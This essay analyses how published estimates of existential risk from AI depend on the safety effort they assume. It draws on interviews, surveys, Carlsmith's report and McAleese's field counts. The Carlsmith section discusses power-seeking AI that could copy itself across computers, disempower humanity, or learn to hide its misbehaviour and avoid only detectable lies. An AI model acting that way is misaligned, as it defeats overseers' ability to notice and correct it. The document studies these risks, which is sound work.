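| Year | AI safety spending | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | FHI and MIRI did almost all the work |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | MIRI grew, and industry researchers began to get involved |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Future of Life Institute grants paid for many small technical projects, and companies invested more |
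| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million | New university centres were starting up |

By 2016 more than 50 organisations had programmes explicitly about AI safety. Farquhar called his 2017 figure a very loose guess. He hadn't asked the new centres how fast they could hire, and he left out both the next round of Future of Life Institute grants and a centre that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was planning.

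Farquhar tried to count money in the year it funded work. The Future of Life Institute awarded its grants in 2015, but he assumed that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. If he had counted the grants when the institute announced them, more of the growth would have fallen in 2015. Where an organisation worked only partly on AI safety, he estimated the safety share from its list of projects.

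He assumed that companies spent $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. At that rate, Google DeepMind's three or four full-time equivalents would cost about $1 million a year, though most joined too late to add much to the 2016 total. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI laboratory, had between 0.5 and 1.5 full-time equivalents. Several people on these teams had moved there from MIRI, FHI or the Future of Life Institute, so some of the growth in spending went to paying the same researchers higher salaries.

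MIRI was still the largest research group at the end of 2016. It had seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had spent two years earlier. Universities were catching up, with a Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and a Center for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, but most academic technical work still came from small projects funded by the Future of Life Institute. Budgets for research on strategy (how governments and companies should handle advanced AI) rose by only about 20% in 2016, while total spending doubled.

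A frozen-effort estimate from the end of 2016 assumes nearly four times the spending of one from 2014, though probably less than four times the work. The 2019 interviews are more useful for comparing estimates than the large 2016 survey of AI researchers, because the interviewers could ask people what they meant.

### The safety-by-default interviews

AI Impacts' *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* describes a project to explore arguments for expecting advanced AI to be safe by default. Asya Bergal and Robert Long did most of the interviews. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, lists the five people they talked to: Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave (then doctoral students at the Berkeley centre), Paul Christiano of OpenAI's safety team, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

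The project looked for people who were relatively optimistic, so their estimates can't represent the safety field of 2019. Nobody seems to have had good data on what the field believed. When Bergal posted a summary of Shah's interview and called his optimism unusual, a commenter asked for evidence. She replied that it was her impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI. Shah guessed that the median researcher at MIRI might put the risk at around 50%, and that even 5% would place him on the pessimistic side at FHI.

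All five interviewees expected AI to improve gradually rather than in a sudden jump. Shah, Gleave and Christiano gave a further reason for hope, saying that AI researchers would fix problems as they came up. This is a prediction about future safety work, and it greatly affects what their estimates mean.

### Shah's 90%

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), held on 6 August, Bergal asked Shah how likely things were to go well by default, without further safety research "by us". Shah said it felt like 80 to 90%, then more like 90%, though he added that 90% was far too confident for somebody who couldn't predict the future. The number soon circulated in several forms.

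| Where the 90% appears | What has a 90% chance of happening | What is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bergal's question in the interview | Things go well | Additional intervention "by us doing safety research or something like that" |
| Bergal's post about the interview | AI systems are safe | "Additional intervention", by nobody in particular |
| AI Impacts' summary | AI doesn't cause human extinction by optimising against humans | "Any additional intervention from current longtermists" |
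| Shah's newsletter, about five months later | AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe | Additional intervention by longtermists |

Longtermists consider improving the long-run future a moral priority, largely because so many people may live in it. Many people who worked on existential risk from AI held this view, and many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In these interviews, "longtermists" roughly means the people who worked on AI safety for such reasons.

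Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, compared the first three wordings in the comments on Bergal's post. He complained that statements about AI risk are hard to compare because everyone includes different things in the "risk". If the chance that things go badly and the chance that AI drives humanity extinct are both 10%, almost no probability is left for bad outcomes that people survive, such as a world that locks in the wrong values forever. Dai found this implication far too strong, and hoped that some organisation would run a careful survey to collect comparable estimates.

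Shah replied that everything he said in the interview, including the 90%, was about "adversarial optimisation", in which an AI system tries to achieve something that conflicts with what humans want. He had asked AI Impacts to add a note saying so to the transcript. He confirmed to another commenter that the figure covered only this kind of risk, and so excluded the misuse of AI by people and indirect dangers such as AI making nuclear war more likely. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, because at another time of day, or in reply to a slightly different question, he might have said 80% or 95%, though probably not 70% or 99%.

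When questioned further, he accepted that adversarial optimisation could permanently ruin the future without killing everyone, and said that for consistency the chance of this could be at most 10%. So his remaining 10% seems to cover existential catastrophe from adversarial optimisation alone. That is broader than extinction, which AI Impacts' summary describes, and much narrower than things failing to go well, which Bergal asked about.

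One of Shah's explanations for the narrow reading is that he expected technical research to matter mainly for adversarial optimisation, and was more hopeful that society could coordinate to deal with the other dangers. The question began "without additional intervention by us doing safety research", so he thought of the danger that such research addresses. The condition about effort therefore changed which event he estimated. Someone asked about the risk "without new AI laws" might have thought of misuse and given a number for that instead.

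Dai raised the point again when Shah summarised four of the interviews in his newsletter under a title about AI risk being solved without longtermists. Dai wanted "AI risk" to mean any existential risk that AI causes, and showed that people had used it that way years earlier. Shah answered that most listeners now took it to mean accidents in which a system pursues goals that aren't ours, and that he preferred to use words the way his audience did. A commenter who had defended the narrow sense mostly accepted Dai's because of the earlier usage. Dai seems to have the better case for comparing estimates from different years. If the meaning of "AI risk" changes with its audience, a series of estimates under that name can rise or fall without anyone changing their mind.

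### With and without longtermists

Shah gave a second figure in a later exchange under Bergal's post. A commenter had argued that companies and countries would take too little care to avoid extinction, since most of the harm would fall on other people and future generations. Shah agreed and said this was why he worked on alignment. But he thought this lack of care was compatible with a risk of 10%, because from an altruistic point of view the risk should be well below 1%.

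Shah then compared his estimate with that of Toby Ord, whose book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, had recently come out. Shah put the risk at 1 in 10 if longtermists took no action, while Ord put it at 1 in 5 if somebody developed AGI this century. Shah said his "unconditional" estimate would be 1 in 20 if action by longtermists could halve the risk. Assuming AGI this century would leave less time to prepare, but would raise that estimate only very slightly. Under the same assumptions, the two men's estimates therefore differed by a factor of about four.

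The headline figures don't show the difference between Ord's estimate and Shah's, because both were 10%. Ord's, which McAleese borrowed, covers the whole century and includes humanity's response, while Shah's assumes that one group of people stops trying.

The commenter had rarely seen anyone treat the absence of safety work as a special condition, and asked whether Shah really expected longtermists to do enough to bring the risk down to 1 in 20. Shah confirmed that "no action from longtermists" was a constraint he had to add to his picture of the world. He said Ord preferred not to add conditions, because it is usually unclear what they exclude, but had liked this one.

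The commenter also asked what a surprising amount of longtermist effort would achieve. Shah guessed that the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 25 or 1 in 30 with a lot more effort, and perhaps 1 in 1,000 if the work were very successful. He reasoned that extra effort from longtermists wouldn't lead everyone else to do much more, and that each additional piece of research would help less than the one before.

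He had been thinking about worlds in which AI improves suddenly, and before the exchange ended he said he should perhaps raise the estimate without longtermists by about five percentage points and the unconditional one by about four.

| Longtermists' future work | Shah's first figure | With the extra risk from sudden progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | about 15% |
| As much as he expected | 5% | about 9% |
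| Much more than he expected | 3–4% | not given |
| Very successful | 0.1% | not given |

The commenter worked out the 9%, and Shah didn't dispute it. Longtermist work halves the risk in the first column but removes only one of the five percentage points that sudden progress adds, so Shah apparently thought such work would do much less good if progress were sudden.

Shah got the 1 in 20 by assuming that longtermists would halve the 1 in 10 risk, so the five-point gap between the two figures doesn't measure what longtermists achieve. He called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. The gap is still useful for comparing estimates, because it shows that a reader who mistook his 10% for a prediction of what would actually happen was overstating his pessimism by a factor of two.

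### Whose work the default leaves out

Near the end of his interview with AI Impacts, Shah described the scenario behind the 90%. In this scenario, the AI safety field vanishes, but its past work remains, and so do conscientious AI researchers, including those who already do safety work without any influence from effective altruism or the rationalists. He thought we would still be fine, because people would notice failures and correct them.

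Shah's default therefore still includes a lot of safety work. He removed future work by longtermists and kept everyone else's, including work that nobody had started in 2019 and that AI researchers would take up only after something went wrong. In his model, which he described in the later exchange, many groups bring their concerns to any decision this important, and longtermists are one of the groups that argue for more caution.

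| Estimate | Longtermists' future work | Other people's future work | Shah's first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-things-considered | As expected | As expected | about 5% |
| Shah's default | None | As expected | about 10% |
| Frozen-effort | At the 2019 level | At the 2019 level | not given |
| No further safety work | None | None | not given |

If more safety work never increases the risk, the last row must be at least 10%, because it removes the fixes Shah expected. The frozen-effort figure must be at least 5% if he expected effort to grow, but it could be above or below 10%. In the frozen-effort case, longtermists keep working, which lowers the risk compared with Shah's default, but other people don't increase their efforts when problems appear, which raises it. The second effect could easily be larger, since Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected other people to respond to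 problems. Although "without additional intervention" sounds like a frozen-effort condition, his 10% can't be used as a frozen-effort estimate.

The estimate depends on whether ordinary researchers would fix problems. Shah gave the example of fairness, where people noticed that AI systems treated groups unfairly and a great deal of research followed. He also thought that companies would be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for anyone else. According to Bergal, researchers at MIRI, by contrast, tended to expect developers to fix only the symptoms and put the system back into use. Gleave, another of the optimists, thought the AI research community was paying too little attention to making its systems reliable.

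A commenter on Shah's newsletter cited the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. The commenter read the crash report as showing that the car couldn't reliably tell dangerous situations from safe ones, and that the engineers had used a hack instead of a proper solution. Shah guessed that the engineers or their managers had known of the risk and thought it worth taking, but he conceded that the case was evidence against his view. He expected much greater care once a warning made it common knowledge that an AI system might kill everyone. Around the same time, talking to researchers at FHI had made him less hopeful about avoiding a race between AI developers, though he remained broadly optimistic.

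This disagreement is about how much safety work other people will do and how good it will be. Two researchers could agree on how hard alignment is and still give very different estimates "without longtermists", because one expects the rest of the field to do the longtermists' work and the other doesn't.

### Christiano's 10%

The same figure came up when AI Impacts talked to Christiano a week after Shah's interview. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) reports his view that there wasn't yet good evidence for confident pessimism, so people's lack of concern in 2019 didn't show that they would stay unconcerned as AI approached human level. Like Shah, he was relying on people to respond later, although they hadn't yet begun to.

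His number measures something different. In Shah's summary, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could bring this down to 5%. Expected value is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. If outcome i has probability pᵢ and destroys a fraction fᵢ of the future's value, then:

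expected loss = Σ pᵢ × fᵢ

Christiano's figure of a 10% expected loss could mean a 10% chance of losing all of the future's value or a 20% chance of losing half of it. If we leave aside futures that are worse than nothing, the chance that AI destroys at least some of that value must be 10% or more, but we can't tell from his figure how much more.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his argument for a low starting point. He thinks the prior probability that any given problem will reduce the future's expected value by 10% should be low, because too many such problems would leave hardly any value to lose. A hundred of them, each removing a tenth of what remained, would leave 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the original value, or about one part in 38,000.

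Commenters on Shah's newsletter objected that this argument shows where most of the value lies, not which world we are probably in. If half of all possible worlds face a hundred such problems and half face none, nearly all the expected value is in the second half, but we are just as likely to be in the first. One commenter compared it to falling from a 90-storey building. It makes sense to plan for a net, since most of the value is in the unlikely case where there is one, but you will probably still hit the ground. The objection seems right about the argument as Shah summarised it. It's hard to know how much of the 10% rested on that argument, since Christiano also had more ordinary reasons for hope.

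Christiano listed several "saving throws", ways the case for doom could fail: there might be no problem, a little effort might be enough to cope with it, or people might agree not to build AI systems that destroy value. The last two involve safety effort, so his 10% estimate, like Shah's, already accounts for work by people other than longtermists. It is less clear whether it also accounts for the work longtermists were already doing. He estimated that "concerted effort" would reduce the loss to 5%, but the starting point for that reduction could be no longtermist effort or the modest amount of 2019.

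### Gleave's three levels of effort

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) comes closest to what a comparison across years would need, because Gleave gave a figure for each of several levels of safety effort. Bergal asked him how likely advanced AI would be to pose a significant risk of harm if effective altruists weren't pushing for AI safety and no safety movement existed outside the AI research community. Gleave said 60 to 70%, assuming somebody built advanced AI. He said this might fall to 30 or 40% if the safety community grew at its current pace, and to 10 or 20% in the best case.

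These figures are several times higher than Shah's, but they are the chance that AI poses a significant risk, not the chance of a catastrophe. A person could be 65% sure that AI poses a significant risk and still think that it will probably do no harm. Gleave seems to have held this view, since earlier in the interview he called himself reasonably optimistic that things would work out okay with no real safety community. He gave about a 10% chance that the problem was so hard that there was probably nothing anyone could do, and a 20 to 30% chance that people would solve it by default unless they were completely careless.

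Gleave's middle case depends on what "current pace" means. By Farquhar's figures, spending doubled in 2016, growing by $3.3 million. Adding $3.3 million a year for ten more years would bring the annual total to about $39 million, while doubling it every year would bring it to $6.7 billion. Gleave presumably had nothing so exact in mind, but after ten years, annual spending "if growth continues" could be anywhere from six to a thousand times what it would be "if effort stays the same."

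He also thought that most research relevant to AI safety came from people who had never heard of AI safety and were simply trying to make their robots or programs do what they wanted. Farquhar's spending figures leave these people out. The figures cover roughly the work that Shah and Gleave excluded from their defaults, and give almost no information about the much larger body of work that the defaults include.

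The two groups also influence each other. Gleave thought a few safety researchers could do a lot of good by persuading the rest of the field to pay attention. If they can, a forecaster who imagines the field without them has to decide whether to also subtract the work they would have prompted others to do. Their influence could also make people pay less attention. In Shah's summary of his interview, Hanson thought it worthwhile for perhaps a hundred people to study the problem now, but feared that the thousands of "fans" of AI safety would cry wolf, and that people would stop listening when doom failed to arrive.

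A default like Shah's also changes from year to year, even if the wording stays the same. He kept the safety field's past work and removed only its future work. A forecaster answering the same question in 2026 would keep seven more years of that work, along with whatever other people had learned from it. Her estimate "without longtermists" could fall for that reason alone. She would also have to sort people into the two groups, which was already awkward in 2019. Christiano, for example, was the kind of safety researcher Shah's scenario removes, but he also worked for a company building advanced AI.

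## 2020 to 2022: expected effort is separated from current effort

Shah's two estimates differed in whether they assumed longtermists would keep working. In March 2020, Toby Ord gave two estimates that differed in what they assumed about everyone's efforts. The one in his book *The Precipice* included the response he expected from humanity. In an interview that month, he also estimated what would happen if people mostly went on as they were.

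### Ord's two figures

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Unaligned AI was the largest risk at 1 in 10, followed by engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, while nuclear war and climate change were each 1 in 1,000. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that 1 in 6 was not a business-as-usual estimate, though people often take such figures to be one. His best guess for business as usual, with humanity mostly ignoring the risks while its power grew, was about 1 in 3.

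He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought humanity would probably remove one of them, and could remove practically all the danger if it made a serious effort. He wondered whether 1 in 3 should be the headline figure, since such an effort could eliminate roughly that much risk.

Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether business as usual meant continuing with about today's effort rather than doing nothing. Ord agreed but said the idea was hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at its present level or that it continues on its present trajectory. He preferred to give his best guess of the chance that something happens, because that is what a probability normally means. This complicates the estimate in a book written to persuade people to act, since it has to allow for the possibility that they take his advice.

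He expected a response to AI and engineered pandemics because both technologies would give signs of their power that nobody could ignore, including near misses. He also hoped that people already worried about these risks would persuade others earlier. But he didn't think an obvious danger would deter everyone, since some nuclear planners had counted the prospect of mutual destruction as an advantage. He also feared that the evidence about AI would stay uncertain, with some people putting the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and that those who thought it small would go ahead.

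The 1 in 3 covers all existential risks together, so it doesn't give a business-as-usual figure for AI. We can work out a range, though, if we assume that AI risk is independent of the other risks and that extra effort never makes either of them worse. Write *a* for the risk from AI and *r* for the risk from everything else. Then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)

With a total of 1 in 6 and *a* at 10%, *r* is about 7.4%. If the total rises to 1 in 3, *a* depends on where the extra risk comes from. Ord reached his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that somebody builds an AI more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future. Keeping the 50% fixed gives the last column.

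| Source of the extra risk under business as usual | AI risk this century | Risk if somebody builds such an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely from other risks | 10% | 20% |
| From all risks in proportion | about 21% | about 42% |
| Entirely from AI | about 28% | about 56% |

The middle row is probably closest to Ord's view, since he expected a response to both of the largest risks. On that row's assumptions, a forecaster who in 2020 put the risk from AI at 20% under business as usual would have been about as worried as Ord, though her estimate was twice the one he published.

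Ord didn't present any of these numbers as precise. He said that someone who put the AI risk at 2% would hold a view not all that different from his, and that little evidence could shift a person's estimate by a factor of five on a question this uncertain. The factor of two between his totals is smaller than the difference he was willing to tolerate about AI. It is still informative because he gave both totals at the same time, so differences in judgement between people can't explain it.

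### Stated and unstated conditions

Aird published *Database of existential risk estimates* a month later. He expected Ord's figures to replace the 2008 conference survey as the numbers everyone quoted, perhaps for another dozen years, and wanted readers to see a wider range of estimates. The 2008 survey had influenced his choice of career, although it had only 13 participants, according to an appendix by Beard and colleagues that he cites.

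Aird put conditional estimates on one sheet and unconditional ones on another. This helps readers avoid comparing an estimate that assumes somebody builds AGI with one that also covers the chance that nobody does. It helps much less with differences in the safety effort that estimates assume, because Aird could sort estimates only by the conditions people had stated. Ord's 10% and the 2008 median of 5% are both worded as unconditional. Ord explained that his figure included humanity's response, but the conference-goers didn't say whether theirs did.

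Under Rowe and Beard's convention, the 2008 figure is a conditional estimate, because it assumes that people stay about as committed to preventing catastrophe as they were that year. So is any other estimate on the unconditional sheet whose author didn't mention future effort. Ord's estimate would stay on that sheet because he did mention it. Readers should therefore move many of the estimates to the conditional sheet only if they accept the convention, and the estimates themselves can't show whether it is right.

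When someone suggested a vague quotation from William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*, Aird noted that it might mean a greater than 50% chance of humanity being wiped out this century, but left the estimate column blank. A missing baseline is harder to notice than a missing number, because an estimate of "5% by 2100" looks complete without a baseline.

### A question that blames too little research

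In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and to some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would turn out far worse than it might have, but they named different causes, one of which was a shortage of safety work.

| Cause named in Bensinger's question | Mean | Median |
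|---|---|---|
| "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | about 30% | 20% |
| "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | about 40% | 30% |

For the first question, respondents estimated how likely it was that too little research would cause a disaster. They did not have to assume that humanity wouldn't do enough, though the question is easy to misread as a frozen-effort question. In a note, Bensinger told respondents to judge what counted as enough by comparing our future with that of a very similar world that made a huge effort. His example was a world in which ten thousand top researchers, running as simulations of human brains, worked on safety for 200 subjective years well before AGI arrived.

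So the question involves two levels of effort, and neither is the level of 2021. One is whatever humanity will really do, and the other is the enormous project in the note. If C is catastrophe, and if the project could never itself cause one, then:

answer to the first question = P(C) − P(C if humanity carries out the enormous project)

The question measures how much of the risk more research could remove, so people with very different views of the danger can give the same answer. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 12% and thinks 2% would remain after the additional research, while a pessimist puts it at 60% and thinks 50% would remain. Both should answer 10%. If the median answer fell from one year to the next, respondents might believe that humanity was already doing more research, or they might have lost hope that research could help.

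Respondents' comments show that they imagined the project differently. One, who answered 15% and 30%, assumed that the researchers would hand a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might not follow it. This person's first answer would rise to 30% if the researchers built the system themselves. Another, who answered 25% and 30%, thought that a civilisation prepared to wait for such a project must also be willing to give up some competitive advantage, and that this willingness alone would remove most of the risk. A third answered 20% and 90% because they thought technical research was necessary but so was a major effort on many other things.

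The second question is the better one to compare with other estimates because respondents answer it based on how much future safety work they expect. Their answers are therefore closer to all-things-considered estimates, although they cover only disasters in which AI systems fail to do what people wanted.

Even then, a 2020 survey of 75 people from much the same field produced lower estimates for any existential catastrophe due to AI, with a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. Its question included the misuse of AI, so the answers should have been higher than those to Bensinger's second question. The comparison is discouraging because the safety field can't have changed enough in the months between the surveys to triple the median, and its growth should have lowered it.

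Part of the gap comes from who answered. Five of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation worked at MIRI, compared with only one of 43 in the 2020 survey. The mean answer to Bensinger's second question among those five was 80%. The answer format may also have mattered. The 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look more normal, while Bensinger asked for a number.

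The 2020 survey included a better question about effort. It asked respondents to imagine a world in which AI safety and governance received no further money or work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationalism. This is close to Shah's default, but the organisers also told respondents to assume that nothing else important differed, including beliefs about how serious or solvable the problem was. Without that instruction, a respondent might reason that these people would stop only if the problem had turned out to be easy, and give a low estimate of the risk for that reason instead of estimating the effect of losing their work.

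Bensinger had also predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a permanent, drastic loss caused by unsolved technical safety problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so on his first question. He suspected that views in the field had shifted since 2017, but also took the result as a reason to doubt his original claim. He had no 2017 survey to compare it with, so the shortfall can't show that anyone became more optimistic, let alone that safety work was the reason.

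### Carlsmith's chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the problem into six premises, whereas the surveys asked people for a single number. The premises make it easier to see where Carlsmith was counting on future safety effort. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy two years before his essay on predictable updating.

His report covers only catastrophes in which AI systems seek power that nobody intended them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each premise is about the period up to 2070 and assumes that the earlier ones are true. The right-hand column lists safety efforts that could make each premise less likely.

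| Premise | Safety effort that could lower its probability |
|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | Limits on development |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Regulation and legal liability |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but look attractive | Alignment research |
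| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage in total | Testing, monitoring and more cautious deployment |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Detecting and correcting failures |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Very little |

The overall estimate is the product of the six probabilities:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ ≈ 5%

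Halving any one of these probabilities halves the total. An alignment breakthrough that halved p₃ would lower the estimate as much as a better response to accidents that halved p₅, so readers can't tell from a change in the total which kind of safety effort the forecaster has in mind.

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. Correction could be as easy as a laboratory shutting down a system that tries to open a Bitcoin wallet. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers. He expected weaker systems would probably misbehave first and give people some warning. Serious incidents could then lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even large-scale bans. As precedents, he mentions the retreat from nuclear power after accidents, and the spread of nuclear weapons,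 which was slower than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950.

He also expected that by the time these systems were operating, the world would be much better than it was in 2021 at detecting and containing dangerous AI, partly with the help of other AI systems. His 5%, an all-things-considered estimate of one kind of catastrophe, therefore accounts for a good deal of safety effort that didn't exist when he wrote.

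A version of this estimate that holds safety effort at its 2021 level would be hard even to imagine. The fifth premise assumes that the fourth is true, and so that AI systems seeking power have already done something like $1 trillion of damage. A forecaster would have to suppose that governments and companies watched this happen and did nothing new. The damage would also be evidence that earlier safety work had failed. The probability of the fifth premise has to reflect both that failure and the new effort that the damage would prompt, and it isn't obvious which should matter more.

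Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher, was more hopeful that people would correct the problem. In a 2020 remark that Carlsmith's report quotes, he argued that if AI improves gradually and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that failed in horrible and confusing ways. A public commenter on Carlsmith's draft pointed to evidence that humanity coordinates better than pessimists suggest, such as the rarity of plane crashes and the absence of a nuclear war after the Second World War.

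Carlsmith thought relying on warnings was too optimistic, even if progress is gradual. People may recognise a problem and still fail to solve it. If developers penalise a system for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would catch. Even when cautious developers understand the danger, less cautious ones may carry on, which puts pressure on the others to keep up. He compared this to climate change, which was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

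His most serious objection is that warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable, because a more capable system can better predict which misbehaviour people will detect. Suppose two forecasters see five years without a serious incident. One who agrees with Garfinkel should become much less worried, because the problem would probably have shown itself by then. One who agrees with Carlsmith should be less reassured, since the lack of incidents might mean either that safety work has succeeded or that the systems have learned to hide their failures. Their estimates would diverge even though they had seen the same safety work and the same results.

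The other common objection was to the argument's form. Bensinger thought that 5% implied far too much confidence that nothing would go wrong, and suspected that multiplying several steps had pushed the number down. Carlsmith himself warns that people may treat the premises as less connected than they are, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra step lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six premises being true, which makes his estimate a lower bound. A difference between his 5% and an estimate made in one step could therefore reflect the method as much as the safety effort assumed.

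### From 5% to over 10%

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a few notes to the report, where he wrote that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave no reasons there and didn't specify which premises he had changed his mind about.

Carlsmith's estimate could have doubled without a major event. If only one premise had changed, its probability would have had to double, but raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, such as from 60% to 69%, would also be enough, since 1.15⁵ is roughly 2. Carlsmith also described his numbers as unstable. In the discussion of the draft, he said that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and that using his lowest and highest figures for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to 40%. His new figure was just above the 1% to 10% range.

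He hadn't assumed that safety effort would stay at its 2021 level, so the rise doesn't reflect a change from one fixed level of effort to another. He may have come to expect powerful systems sooner, decided that alignment was harder, or become less hopeful that people would correct failures in time. In the last case, he would have lowered his forecast of future safety effort or of how well it would work, and he could have done so even if there was more effort in 2022 than in 2021.

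This third possibility cannot arise in a frozen-effort series, where the forecaster assumes a level of effort rather than predicting it. In an all-things-considered series, it can account for a large part of the change. A forecaster who expected the safety field to triple in size could reasonably raise her estimate if it only doubled.

### McAleese's model of time and effort

In the report's first premise, the arrival of advanced AI is a yes-or-no question with a deadline in 2070. McAleese, writing in August 2022, was interested in the date itself, because a later arrival gives researchers more time. If superintelligence arrives in year T, his guesses give:

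risk(T) = 50% − 1 point × (T − 2022)

At this rate, it would take about 50 years to solve alignment, by which he means reducing the risk to something like 1 in 1,000. He based the straight line on a guess about how several influences would combine. Researchers will probably solve the easiest problems first, which would make the risk fall quickly at first and then more slowly. A growing number of researchers would speed up the work, although each person may become less productive as the field grows. Research should also become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because people will have a better idea of which AI techniques it will use.

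McAleese adds that even if progress is uneven, the average rate will still be linear. This is true, but an average over 50 years doesn't determine how much of the work will be finished after 20. If most of the useful research has to wait until people know what kind of system they are making safe, the risk in 2042 could still be close to 50%, rather than the 30% the line gives. If the easy problems matter most, it could be well below 30%.

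The model also assumes that the only harm from waiting is exposure to other dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented. Following Bostrom, he distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single transition. An asteroid impact is a state risk, and the creation of superintelligence is a step risk. A year's delay lowers the step risk by one point but adds another year of state risk, and it may leave people to face other new technologies without a superintelligence's help. Delay is worthwhile as long as each year adds less than one point of risk from these other dangers.

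Natural risks are far below that. McAleese takes Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 a century for all of them together, which adds 0.0001 percentage points a year. Even the 7.4% that Ord's totals imply for all risks other than AI combined averages less than 0.1 points a year. That average could be misleading, because engineered diseases and other new technologies may become much more dangerous later in the century. A delay could also increase the risk from AI itself if war broke out, or if computing power built up and a sudden advance in software let developers use it all at once.

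Ord uses "business as usual" to mean that today's effort continues, and Koehler had specifically checked that he did not mean doing nothing at all. McAleese uses the phrase to mean no effort. He correctly notes that Ord's 10% already includes a significant future effort, then writes that the risk would probably be far higher in "a business-as-usual scenario without any effort to align AI". The difference between the two baselines is large on McAleese's own figures, since even the limited work done by 2022 lowers the risk by perhaps 40 percentage points.

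His model also shows how a change in a forecast about timing can look like a change in judgement about safety. He reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had recently moved her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, from 2050 to 2040. If we treat this as the date of superintelligence, the risk in the model rises from 22% to 32%, although nobody is doing less safety work each year and alignment is no harder. To bring the risk back to 22%, researchers would have to remove 28 points of risk in 18 years instead of 28, which is about 1.6 points a year instead of 1. A frozen-effort estimate would rise by the same ten points, because it fixes how much work people do each year but not how many years they have.

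## 2022 to 2026: what "current effort" came to include

McAleese's model gives every year of safety work the same weight, but the number of people doing the work was growing quickly when he published it. He estimates that there were about 400 full-time-equivalent workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so a forecaster who says "given current effort" in 2026 is assuming much more effort than one who said it in 2022. How much more depends on the measure, and some of the obvious measures have moved in opposite directions.

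### Counting people

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about 70 organisations that do technical safety research and nearly 50 that do other safety work, such as policy research and advocacy.

| Kind of work | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 2 times |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 5 times |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 2.75 times |

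For each organisation, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and the research its staff had produced, then made what he calls an intuitive guess.

Some of the growth in the table comes from better counting, because the 2025 list includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from that year's list. Adding up the 2025 staff of every listed technical organisation that existed in 2022 gives a 2022 total of about 385 FTEs rather than 300. On that basis, technical staff grew by a little under 60% in three years instead of doubling. The 385 is probably too high, though, because it assumes that each organisation was already at its 2025 size in 2022.

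McAleese makes the same assumption for every earlier year, which distorts the oldest figures most. He estimates about 50 technical FTEs for 2015. He places 30 of them at Google DeepMind, where AI Impacts found only three or four at the end of 2016. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that his own estimate was too high.

Another commenter argued that the current total is too low. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 his estimate for 2016 was more than 100. If he tends to discover people years after they start, he is probably missing many now. The commenter put the undercount at 50–100%, which would mean roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, and that his old method had assumed each one grew gradually from a single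 person. The change of method must account for part of the revision, so the undercount is probably smaller than the commenter suggested.

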